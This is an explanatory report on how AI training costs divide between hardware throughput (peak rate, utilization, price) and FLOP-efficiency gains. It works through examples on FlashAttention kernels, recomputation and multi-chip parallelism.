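# Hardware-throughput gains and FLOP-efficiency gains in accounts of AI progress

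## The factors that make up the cost of training

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a rule for combining them with an input, such as a stretch of text, to get an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training means searching for good parameter values. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how far off the outputs are, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. The work is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and developers buy or rent specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), to do it.

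Reaching a given level of performance has become much cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of image classifiers. Training one to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Part of that fall came from hardware, since chips now perform more operations per second and per dollar, and part came from better training methods, which reach the same accuracy with fewer operations. Working out how much each contributed is mostly a matter of keeping track of the quantities involved, but several have similar names, and confusing them gives the wrong split.

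### Loss and required FLOPs

Judging whether two models reach "the same performance" requires a measure, and for language models the usual one is the loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over a large amount of text. A loss of 3 in natural-log units means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 5 percent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 percent. The training loss is the average over the text the model learns from, and the test loss is the average over text held back from training.

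Loss falls slowly and fairly predictably as training compute grows. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law in which test loss is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.05, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Under this law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4 percent, and lowering the loss by 5 percent takes about 2.8 times the compute. Later fits add a floor below which loss cannot fall, so these exact numbers apply to the models of 2020. The general shape of the curve still explains much of the difficulty in estimating progress, because a small error in judging two models equally good leads to a large error in the estimated difference in compute between them.

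A recipe's required FLOPs, written F, is the amount of arithmetic it needs to reach a stated loss or benchmark score. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The literature confuses the amount with the rate often enough that the units are worth checking every time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research institute Epoch AI, uses FLOP for an amount but spells it out in a footnote as operations per second. Kaplan and colleagues measure the amount in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.

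For the transformer, the network design behind current language models, a short formula gives the FLOP count. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. On the way forward through the network, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. On the way back, the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. That takes two further multiplications of the same size at every layer, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives: one for the layer's own parameters, the other for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to continue the calculation. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, and the total is 6:

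F ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a recipe that has just reached the stated loss, this is F. For any other run it is simply the compute the run used.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which tokens exchange information, which takes more arithmetic per token as the text gets longer. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates that attention adds a fraction T/(8W) to the rest of the arithmetic, where T is the text length in tokens and W is the width of the network. A network with a width of 8,192 that reads 4,096 tokens at a time therefore does about 6 percent more arithmetic than the rule predicts, and the omission becomes serious only when texts run to tens of thousands of tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the rule against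 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25.

Differences in how parameters and operations are counted cause more problems than approximation does. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the parameter count N must include only the parameters active for each token. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, while the Chinchilla scaling study of 2022 included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. Some profiling software counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation because the chip performs both in one instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, as chip makers do in their specifications. Dividing the software's FLOP count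 by the chip's specified peak rate therefore gives a result that is off by a factor of two.

### Peak rate, utilization and price

A chip's specification sheet lists its peak FLOP/s, written P. In 16-bit arithmetic, P is 312 trillion operations per second for NVIDIA's A100 and about 989 trillion for the later H100. The peak depends on the number format, or how many bits represent each number. Erben and colleagues report that 8-bit formats typically run at twice the 16-bit rate. Specification sheets also list a higher peak that assumes half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training cannot rely on that pattern, so the lower, "dense" figure is the relevant one.

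No training run sustains the peak. The arithmetic units wait for data to arrive from the chip's memory or from other chips, and some calculations can't begin until others finish. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU), written u, is the FLOPs per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by peak FLOP/s. Engineers usually calculate the operations rather than measuring them directly. They multiply the tokens processed per second by 6N plus a term for attention, then divide by the combined peak of all the chips, as in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). Erben and colleagues put typical values for language models between 20 and 60 percent. Better software can raise u on the same chip. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention with less traffic to and from memory.

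Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) is similar to MFU but counts every operation the chip executes, including recomputation that training doesn't strictly require. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them can exhaust a chip's memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOPs per parameter per token to the 6 that training requires, which makes HFU a third higher than MFU without any additional learning.

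*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives figures that show why the distinction between MFU and HFU matters. For a model of 175 billion parameters on A100s, a training step took 18.13 seconds with full recomputation. Recomputing only selected parts and spreading the stored results over more chips cut this to 13.75 seconds, with an MFU of 51.4 percent and an HFU of 52.8 percent. Since the model was the same, the step times imply an MFU of about 39 percent before the change, and adding the repeated forward pass gives an HFU of about 52 percent. The chips were therefore about as busy before the change as after it, but a quarter of their operations had been repeats. This report uses MFU because it reflects the whole improvement, while HFU barely changes. The required FLOPs stayed the same, so this was a throughput gain, a rise in the useful FLOP/s achieved.

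MFU alone doesn't measure a chip's speed, because it is relative to the chip's peak throughput. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady MFU of 21 percent for pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, calculated against a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. That is roughly 470 trillion useful operations per second per chip, compared with 160 trillion for an A100 at a higher MFU of 51.4 percent.

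Price-performance measures how much computing a dollar buys, and it takes two forms. For a purchased chip, it is peak FLOP/s per dollar of chip price. *GATE* gives a price of about $30,000 for an H100 with a peak near 10^15 FLOP/s, so a dollar buys about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 10^18 FLOPs for each year the chip runs at its peak rate. For a rented chip, it is the number of peak FLOPs a dollar buys, written p, which equals the peak rate multiplied by the rental time a dollar pays for. Converting between the two requires guessing how long the chip will stay in service and allowing for power, cooling and networking, which add substantially to the cost of a large cluster.

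### Two identities and an invented run

With these pieces the cost of training follows in two steps. A cluster of n chips delivers n × P × u useful operations per second, so

time = F / (n × P × u)

The rental bill is the number of chips, multiplied by the time, multiplied by the rent per chip per second. Substituting the first line cancels n. What remains of the chip is its peak rate divided by its rent, which is p:

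cost = F / (p × u)

EleutherAI, an open research group, gives the first identity in its 2023 guide *Transformer Math 101* as throughput × time = 6 × parameters × tokens. Erben and colleagues, and Epoch AI in its guide, rearrange it to estimate an unknown FLOP count from the number of chips, days of training, peak throughput and utilization. The second identity covers only the final training run and excludes salaries, failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

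Suppose a developer needs to train a model of 50 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens to just reach its target loss. F is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 FLOPs. The developer rents 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a price of $2 an hour, and achieves an MFU (u) of 25 percent. The cluster delivers 2.5 × 10^17 useful FLOP/s, so the run takes 3.6 million seconds, which is 1,000 hours or about six weeks. A dollar buys 1,800 seconds on one chip, so p is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOPs per dollar. Dividing F by p × u gives $2 million, the same as a million chip-hours at $2 each.

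Now change one thing at a time.

| Change | FLOP count | Time | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 × 10^23 | 1,000 hours | $2 million |
| F halved by a better recipe | 4.5 × 10^23 | 500 hours | $1 million |
| u doubled, from 25 to 50 percent | 9 × 10^23 | 500 hours | $1 million |
| Chips with twice the peak at the same rent | 9 × 10^23 | 500 hours | $1 million |
| Twice as many chips, u unchanged | 9 × 10^23 | 500 hours | $2 million |

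The changes in the second, third and fourth rows reduce the cost of training equally, but only the better recipe reduces the number of FLOPs. This difference has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs could get below that threshold by halving F but not by doubling u, although both would save the same amount of money.

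Because the cost identity contains only multiplication and division, the new cost divided by the old is the ratio of the F's, divided by the ratio of the p's and by the ratio of the u's. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so growth rates expressed as doublings per year add. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of price-performance about every two years, which is 0.5 doublings a year, and a halving of the FLOPs needed for 93 percent on ImageNet every nine months, which is 1.33 halvings a year. Together they make 1.83 halvings of cost a year, with the fall in FLOPs contributing 73 percent of the total. Over four years that predicts a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the 200-fold drop from $1,000 to $5. The agreement is probably closer than the inputs justify, since the two trends cover different periods, each price is a single data point, and the sum ignores utilization. Any division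 of the credit between hardware and FLOP efficiency uses this arithmetic, which only works if each gain enters exactly one of the terms.

### Two ways to split effective compute

Effective compute is a single number that accounts for both the amount of arithmetic in training and improvements in the training recipe. It equals physical training FLOPs multiplied by the FLOP-efficiency gain since a reference date. If today's recipe needs a third of the FLOPs that the reference recipe needed to reach the same loss, a run of 10^24 FLOPs amounts to 3 × 10^24 effective FLOPs. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* defines it the same way but cautions that this is too simple, because a single multiplier is accurate only if an innovation saves the same proportion of FLOPs at every scale of training. Some innovations save more at larger scales.

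Even granting a single multiplier, there are two natural places to draw the line between resources and efficiency. Physical FLOPs are the product n × t × P × u, with t the running time. Write A for the FLOP-efficiency gain, and split the peak P into the chip's 16-bit peak, P16, and a factor k for any faster number format: 1 for 16-bit training, 2 for an 8-bit format that doubles the peak. Then

effective compute = (n × t × P16 × k × u) × A

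effective compute = (n × t × P16) × (k × u × A)

The first line is compute times FLOP-efficiency, and the second is hardware-hours times hardware-efficiency. In the second line, the first bracket is chip time weighted by a fixed measure of chip speed, so an hour on an H100 counts as 3.2 hours on an A100. The second bracket covers everything the developer does with that time. Both lines give the same product, but the second counts utilization and number format as part of efficiency instead of resources.

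The choice of split can greatly change how much progress is credited to compute. Suppose the invented developer later uses its 1,000 chips for another 1,000 hours. It has moved to an 8-bit format that doubles the peak, raised u from 25 to 40 percent of that higher peak, and found a recipe that needs a third of the FLOPs. Assume that the lower precision doesn't harm the model. Physical compute has grown 3.2-fold and FLOP-efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown 9.6-fold. On the first split, slightly more than half of the progress (in logarithms) came from "more compute". On the second split, the whole 9.6-fold gain counts as efficiency, because the developer rented the same chips for the same time. Both descriptions are correct, but a reader told only that "compute grew 3.2-fold" will probably assume that the developer used a bigger cluster.

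The split between k and u also depends on the convention used. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of training and serving systems, calculates MFU using the declared chip's 16-bit peak. Under that convention, an 8-bit run has k equal to 1 and the faster format appears as higher utilization, so the developer above would have an MFU of 80 percent instead of 40. The effective compute is unchanged, but combining the 80 percent figure with a doubled peak counts the same gain twice.

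Which split is better depends on the question. The first suits questions about FLOP thresholds or about scaling laws, which take FLOPs as their input, while the second suits questions about what a fixed cluster or stock of chips can produce. Models that start from dollars also need to account for utilization, which is easy to omit. *GATE* writes the cost of an effective FLOP as 1 / (H × S), where H is hardware efficiency in FLOPs per year per dollar and S is software efficiency in effective FLOPs per FLOP. This formula has no separate term for u, so a gain in utilization must be counted in H or S, or left out.

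The distinction matters because the gains differ in how far they can go and who benefits. Utilization has a ceiling on any given chip. A developer at 25 percent can gain at most a factor of four, and Epoch AI considers, in its guide, values above 75 percent very unlikely even on a single GPU. The gain from a faster number format is also limited by what the chip's circuits support. Peak rates can keep rising with each chip generation, but only those who buy or rent the new chips benefit, whereas a recipe that lowers required FLOPs makes every installed chip more productive and helps anyone who learns it. If the recipe is easy to copy, a laboratory that was behind can catch up without new hardware, and a fixed FLOP threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. Pilz and colleagues add that this need not close the gap with the largest investors, who can use the same recipe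 with more compute to train a better model.

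## Faster arithmetic inside one chip: fused kernels and FlashAttention

Even a single chip, with no other chips to wait for, rarely gets close to 100 percent MFU, mainly because its arithmetic units can process numbers much faster than its memory can deliver them.

A GPU has a large memory beside the processor and a small one on the processor itself. According to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), the H100's large memory holds 80 GB and transfers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, while its small memory holds only about 30 MB in total but transfers about 31 trillion. Parameters and intermediate results are stored in the large memory, and the chip has to move them to the processor before it can compute with them. In the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number, the H100's arithmetic units could carry out about 590 operations. Unless the chip uses each number many times,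 these units spend most of their time idle.

### The roofline rule

A simple rule gives the highest rate an operation can reach:

achieved FLOP/s = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the peak rate, B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs the chip performs per byte it moves. The rule gives an upper limit because it assumes that computing and moving data overlap perfectly. On the H100, whose 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, the two terms are equal at about 295 FLOPs per byte. Operations below that intensity are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

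For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers requires 2 × 8,192³ FLOPs, or 1.1 trillion. Reading both inputs once and writing the result moves 403 million bytes, so I is about 2,730. B × I is then more than nine times the peak, so the peak is the limit, and the multiplication takes at least 1.1 milliseconds. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports that optimised matrix multiplication reaches 80 to 90 percent of peak.

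An elementwise operation treats each number separately. Doubling every entry of one of those matrices, for example, takes 67 million FLOPs. Each entry requires reading 2 bytes and writing 2, so I is 0.25 and the limit is 0.84 trillion FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the peak. The operation takes 0.08 milliseconds, which is 1/14 of the matrix multiplication's time for 1/16,384 of its arithmetic. Elementwise work runs on the chip's general-purpose units instead of the tensor cores that multiply matrices, but memory bandwidth is still what limits its speed. NVIDIA's datasheet lists a 32-bit peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s for those units on the H100, 80 times what the memory allows here.

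A chip with twice the peak arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would halve the time of the multiplication but would not speed up the doubling operation. FLOP counts therefore predict running time poorly when a network does much of its work on numbers it uses only once or twice.

### Kernel fusion

A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as a single unit. It loads its inputs from the large memory, computes, and writes its outputs back. In a straightforward implementation, each step of the network is a separate kernel, so one step writes its output to the large memory and the next reads it back. Kernel fusion combines several steps into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate results on the processor.

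Suppose a network adds a constant to every entry of the same matrix, then applies a simple nonlinear function, then multiplies by a scaling factor.

| | Reads of the matrix | Writes of the matrix | Data moved | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate kernels | 3 | 3 | 805 MB | 0.24 ms |
| One fused kernel | 1 | 1 | 268 MB | 0.08 ms |

The arithmetic is the same in both rows, but the fused version is three times as fast. Training reduces the benefit somewhat. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the backward pass needs some of the intermediate values, so a fused kernel may still have to write them out. In this example, saving one of them would raise the number of trips from two to three.

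### FlashAttention step by step

Attention is a harder case because its intermediate results are very large. For each token, the network computes three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value, where d is usually 64 or 128. It then multiplies each token's query by every token's key, entry by entry, and sums the products to get a score. For a text of T tokens, these scores form a T × T table. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides the results by their sum, which gives a second T × T table of weights, with each row summing to 1. The output for a token is the average of all the values, weighted by that token's row. The network does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

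The standard implementation of attention writes the scores to the large memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to average the values. With T = 8,192 tokens, the scores and weights each take 134 MB per head, so these two writes and two reads move 537 MB. The queries, keys, values and outputs together add only about 8 MB. With d = 128, the two matrix multiplications need 4 × T² × d FLOPs, or 34 billion, which is 63 FLOPs per byte moved. The roofline limit on an H100 is then about 210 trillion FLOP/s, or 21 percent of peak, even though nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication.

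FlashAttention does the whole calculation in one kernel and never writes either table to the large memory. Its first technique is tiling, in which the kernel loads a block of queries, perhaps 128 of them, into the small memory and then brings in the keys and values one block at a time. (The 2022 version looped over the blocks in the opposite order.) Each pair of blocks produces a small square of scores, which the kernel uses immediately and then discards.

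The difficulty is the softmax, which divides by the total of a whole row when the kernel has seen only part of it. Implementations also subtract the row's largest score before exponentiating, to keep the results within the range of the number format, and the largest score may still be to come. FlashAttention gets round both problems with a running softmax. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ, and a weighted sum of values, o. When a new block arrives with scores s_j and values v_j, it updates them:

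m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) × v_j

The factor e^(m − m′) rescales the old sums to the new maximum. After the last block, the output is o / ℓ.

To illustrate the rescaling, suppose a row has four scores whose exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1, with values 8, 4, 2 and 16. Ordinary softmax gives (8 + 8 + 8 + 16) / 8 = 5. With blocks of two, the largest exponential in the first block is 2, so ℓ is ½ + 1 = 1.5 and o is ½ × 8 + 4 = 8. The second block raises the largest exponential to 4, so the existing ℓ and o are multiplied by ½ before the new terms are added. Now ℓ is 0.75 + 1 + 0.25 = 2, and o is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. The output is 10 / 2, again 5.

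The result is the same because subtracting a number from the scores scales o and ℓ by the same factor, which cancels in the division. FlashAttention therefore computes exact attention, and on a real chip its output differs from that of the standard implementation only through rounding. Shah and colleagues compared 16-bit implementations with a 64-bit reference and found that the standard one had 1.7 times as much error as the second and third versions of FlashAttention, because those versions keep intermediate results in 32 bits.

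FlashAttention computes attention exactly, whereas many earlier methods approximated it to cut the FLOP count. Dao and colleagues observe that many of those methods ran no faster than standard attention because they did not reduce memory traffic. FlashAttention's FLOPs and memory traffic still grow with the square of the text length, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) stresses, but its memory traffic has a far smaller constant factor than standard attention's.

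The backward pass uses recomputation. It needs the weights again, and a standard implementation would have stored them. FlashAttention stores only the outputs and the softmax totals, then recalculates the scores and weights block by block in the small memory. That adds one matrix multiplication to the backward pass, making five instead of four, on top of the two in the forward pass. The chip does more arithmetic and finishes sooner, as Dao and colleagues found on an A100 with the attention layer of GPT-2 medium, a language model from 2019, at 1,024 tokens:

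| Forward and backward pass | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Executed FLOPs (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Traffic to and from large memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Running time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Executed FLOPs rose by 13 percent, while memory traffic fell by a factor of 9 and running time by a factor of 5.7. The ratio of the FLOP counts is safer to use than the counts themselves. With 16 heads and the stated batch of 64 texts, the formula above gives 275 billion FLOPs for the forward pass alone.

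In the cost identity, this is a throughput gain. Required FLOPs (F) don't change, because the model is the same and recomputed work isn't counted, while u for the attention step rises 5.7-fold. Crediting FlashAttention with a compute-equivalent gain as well would count the same improvement twice unless it is taken out of u. Memory use also grows with the length of the text instead of its square, which makes longer texts practical, so FlashAttention changes what developers train as well as how fast they train it.

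### Later versions and the moving bottleneck

On the A100, Dao measured the first FlashAttention at only 30 to 50 percent of the chip's peak throughput in the forward pass and 25 to 35 percent in the backward pass. Memory traffic was no longer the only bottleneck. An A100 performs 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other 32-bit arithmetic, so each operation outside the matrix multiplications takes 16 times as long. FlashAttention-2 reduces these slower operations by postponing the division by ℓ to the end, and it spreads the work more evenly over the chip. It also skips blocks that pair tokens only with later tokens, since each token in a language model may attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Later versions were written for new chips. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) targets NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which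 includes the B200.

| Version | Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Best rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 312 | about 156 | 50% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 312 | about 228 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 989 | about 346 | 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 989 | 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,613 | 71% |

The approximate rates are the reported share multiplied by the peak. Between the second row and the fourth, the best rate and the peak both rose about 3.2-fold, while the share of peak barely moved. Moving the old kernel to the new chip raised the rate only about 1.5-fold, and the rest of the gain came from rewriting the kernel. An analyst who saw only those two rows would credit the whole gain to the chip, but both the chip and the rewrite were necessary. Multiplying P by u gives the right total but doesn't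 show how much software work went into keeping u where it was. A rewritten kernel can also be unusable on a later chip, as FlashAttention-3 is on the B200.

Each rewrite of FlashAttention had to deal with a different bottleneck, because chip makers have sped up matrix multiplication more than other operations. At a head dimension of 128, attention performs 512 matrix FLOPs for every exponential. The H100 computes 3.9 trillion exponentials per second, about 1/256 of its matrix rate, so the exponentials take half as long as the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-3 runs the two at the same time, with one group of threads computing the exponentials for the softmax while another multiplies matrices. It also overlaps them within each group. In one test the full design reached 661 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 582 trillion without this second overlap.

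The B200 doubled each core's matrix throughput per clock cycle but did not speed up the exponential unit or increase the small memory's bandwidth. Zadouri and colleagues applied the roofline idea to each of these resources separately. For a typical forward tile, the matrix multiplications and the exponentials take 2,048 cycles each, and small-memory traffic takes 1,536. In the backward pass, small-memory traffic takes 3,328 cycles and the matrix multiplications take 2,560. FlashAttention-4 therefore calculates 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials with a polynomial on the general-purpose units, and the approximation error disappears in 16-bit rounding. It also rescales the running sums only when the maximum has risen enough to matter. In the backward pass, it pairs up cores to share data, which reduces small-memory traffic to 2,688 cycles.

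Attention in 16-bit arithmetic has little speed left to gain on this chip. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports a forward pass 13 percent faster than FlashAttention-4 when every token attends to every other. Applied to the table's 1,613 trillion, that would suggest a best rate of roughly 1,800 trillion, or about 80 percent of peak. In one profile the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing the remaining idle time would add less than 4 percent. Language models use the version restricted to earlier tokens, where the new kernel is 8 percent faster in the backward pass and slightly slower in the forward pass. Its unrestricted forward pass is also somewhat less exact, because it approximates every exponential and subtracts a preset number from the scores. If that made a model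 need more training to reach the same loss, the extra training would show up in F, which a kernel benchmark doesn't measure.

The newest kernels use 4-bit arithmetic, and they run into the same imbalance sooner. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports rates above 3,100 trillion FLOP/s on the B300, whose 4-bit peak is 1.5 times that of the earlier GB200. On texts of 32,768 tokens, the B300 reached 2,945 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than the GB200's 2,998 trillion. The B300's higher peak gave no overall advantage there because the softmax steps and the movement of data between them didn't speed up in proportion. *FLAMIA* (2026) extends 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels to the backward pass, which training needs.

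### From one step to the whole run

Attention is only part of a training step. If a step takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes g times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

In a hypothetical network of width 8,192, everything except attention runs at 60 percent of peak. Standard attention runs at 20 percent, close to the roofline limit worked out above, and a fused kernel triples that to 60 percent. The previous section's formula from *How To Scale Your Model* gives attention's share of the arithmetic.

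| | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention FLOPs relative to all other FLOPs | 6% | 100% |
| Share of time in attention before, f | 16% | 75% |
| Speedup of the whole run | 1.12 | 2.0 |
| MFU before | 54% | 30% |
| MFU after | 60% | 60% |

The same kernel can give one developer a 12 percent gain and another a twofold gain. With short texts, training would run only 1.19 times as fast even if attention took no time. A trend estimate that applies a kernel's speedup to the cost of training would overstate the gain in both cases. On a large cluster, the gain is usually even smaller because the chips also spend time waiting for each other.

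The 2022 measurements follow this pattern. BERT-large, with texts of 512 tokens, reached its target accuracy in 17.4 minutes instead of 20.0, each give or take about a minute and a half. GPT-2 medium, with texts of 1,024 tokens, took 6.9 days instead of the 11.5 it needed with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software. Training was therefore 1.7 times faster, while the attention step was 5.7 times faster. By Amdahl's law, attention would have taken nearly half the original time, although it accounts for only about 11 percent of the FLOPs. The true share may have been different, because Megatron-LM already fused some of attention's steps and the two programs probably differed in other ways. The measured speedup depends as much on the baseline as on the kernel. It is threefold against the slower Hugging Face implementation, which needed 21 days.

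### Recomputation and the gap between HFU and MFU

When developers recompute whole layers to save memory, the run executes a third more arithmetic than the model requires.

Suppose that the developer of the invented run, which needs 9 × 10^23 FLOPs on 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, has room for only small batches of text without recomputation and reaches an MFU of 40 percent. HFU is also 40 percent, and the run takes 625 hours. The developer then turns on full recomputation and uses the freed memory for larger batches, which keep the chips busier. HFU rises to 53 percent, but the chips must now execute 1.2 × 10^24 FLOPs, so MFU stays at 40 percent and the run still takes 625 hours and costs the same. Full recomputation shortens a run only if it raises HFU by more than a third. Developers often accept a longer run anyway, because the model wouldn't otherwise fit in memory.

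FlashAttention's recomputation affects speed differently from repeating an entire layer because standard attention left the arithmetic units idle while data moved. The extra FLOPs therefore added almost no time, and they saved a great deal of memory traffic. Repeating an entire layer mostly repeats large matrix multiplications, which were already keeping those units busy, so the extra FLOPs take extra time.

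Published kernel speeds can also include recomputed work. Shah et al. and Zadouri et al. count the backward pass of attention as 2.5 times the FLOPs of the forward pass, because they include the recomputed scores. Without the recomputation, the ratio would be 2. Their backward-pass rates are therefore in effect HFU figures, and a backward-pass kernel that reaches 70 percent of peak by this count has an MFU of 56 percent. Their forward-pass rates need no correction.

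## Keeping large clusters busy: what utilization figures show

Fused kernels speed up the work inside one chip, but large language models train on thousands of chips at once, which adds other delays. Chips wait for data from each other, for earlier stages of the calculation, for the slowest chip in the group, and for repairs when something breaks, all of which lowers u. Engineers have become much better at limiting these losses, yet the utilization that developers report for their largest runs has not clearly risen since 2022.

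### Dividing a model among chips

At 16 bits each, the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, more memory than ten H100s have, and training needs several times that much additional memory for gradients and other records. Developers therefore have to split the model as well as the data across GPUs. They usually combine three methods, which *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes for NVIDIA's training software.

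In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch (the texts the model reads before each update). The groups then add up their gradients, which give the direction of change for each parameter, so that all the copies stay identical. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a slice of every large matrix and combine their partial results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its output to the next group.

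These methods move very different amounts of data. A model of GPT-3's size, with a width of 12,288, can be split over eight chips by tensor parallelism and into eight stages of 12 layers. Under Narayanan and colleagues' formulas, each chip then moves about 4.2 GB for tensor parallelism per 2,048-token text, while only about 0.1 GB passes between neighbouring stages. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server, where eight GPUs share fast direct links, and use the slower network between servers for the other two methods.

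A pipeline also wastes time at both ends of every batch. The last stage has nothing to do until the first text reaches it, and the first stages run out of work before the last ones finish. Developers cut the batch into m microbatches so that all the stages soon have something to work on. With p stages, the idle time (the "bubble") as a fraction of useful time is

bubble = (p − 1) / m

Suppose 1,024 chips hold 16 copies of a model, each split eight ways by tensor parallelism and into eight pipeline stages. A batch of 1,024 texts gives each copy 64 texts, which it processes one at a time, so the bubble is 7/64, or 11 percent. If the developer doubles the chips to hold 32 copies but keeps the batch size the same, each copy gets 32 texts and the bubble grows to 22 percent. The larger cluster then processes a batch only 1.82 times as fast, even if communication takes no time. Interleaving shrinks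 the bubble by giving each chip several smaller sets of layers from different parts of the model. Four sets per chip would reduce it to 5.5 percent, but the stages would exchange data four times as often.

A larger batch would also shrink the bubble. But Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) warn in *Megatron-LM* that very large batches can reduce accuracy or slow learning, in which case a higher F offsets part of the gain in u.

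To measure how much the division of work matters, Narayanan and colleagues compared their combination of all three methods with ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism that spreads the stored parameters over all the chips and has each chip fetch the parts it needs. They ran the comparison on A100s, with a model of 175 billion parameters and a fixed batch of 1,536 texts.

| | 384 chips | 1,536 chips |
|---|---|---|
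| ZeRO-3, trillion FLOP/s per chip | 144 | 44 |
| ZeRO-3, days for 300 billion tokens | 90 | 74 |
| Three methods combined, trillion FLOP/s per chip | 153 | 141 |
| Three methods combined, days for 300 billion tokens | 84 | 23 |

With ZeRO-3, quadrupling the number of chips shortened training by 16 days but more than tripled the rental bill. Each chip's share of the batch fell from four texts to one, which left too little computation to cover the time spent fetching parameters. A better-tuned ZeRO-3 run might have lost less efficiency, because the team that ran the comparison also wrote the software that outperformed ZeRO-3, and developers can combine ZeRO-3 with tensor parallelism.

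### Hiding communication and coping with failures

A chip can compute and communicate at the same time, as long as its next calculation doesn't depend on the data being transferred. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance's training system does this for each kind of parallelism. The system fetches parameters before a set of layers needs them and sends gradients as soon as that set has finished. It separates sending from receiving in the pipeline, so that a slow receive doesn't delay a send. For tensor parallelism, it cuts large matrix multiplications into pieces and transfers one piece while computing another.

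Jiang and colleagues added their changes to Megatron-LM one at a time, using a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs from the same generation as the A100.

| Change | Effect on MFU |
|---|---|
| Megatron-LM before the changes | 47.7% |
| Two changes to the model's layers and attention | +5.6 points |
| Overlapping communication with computation | +6.2 points |
| Faster kernels | +1.7 points |
| Data loading and other fixes | +1.1 points |
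| Three times the batch, with a different optimizer | +3.0 points |
| All changes together | 65.3% |

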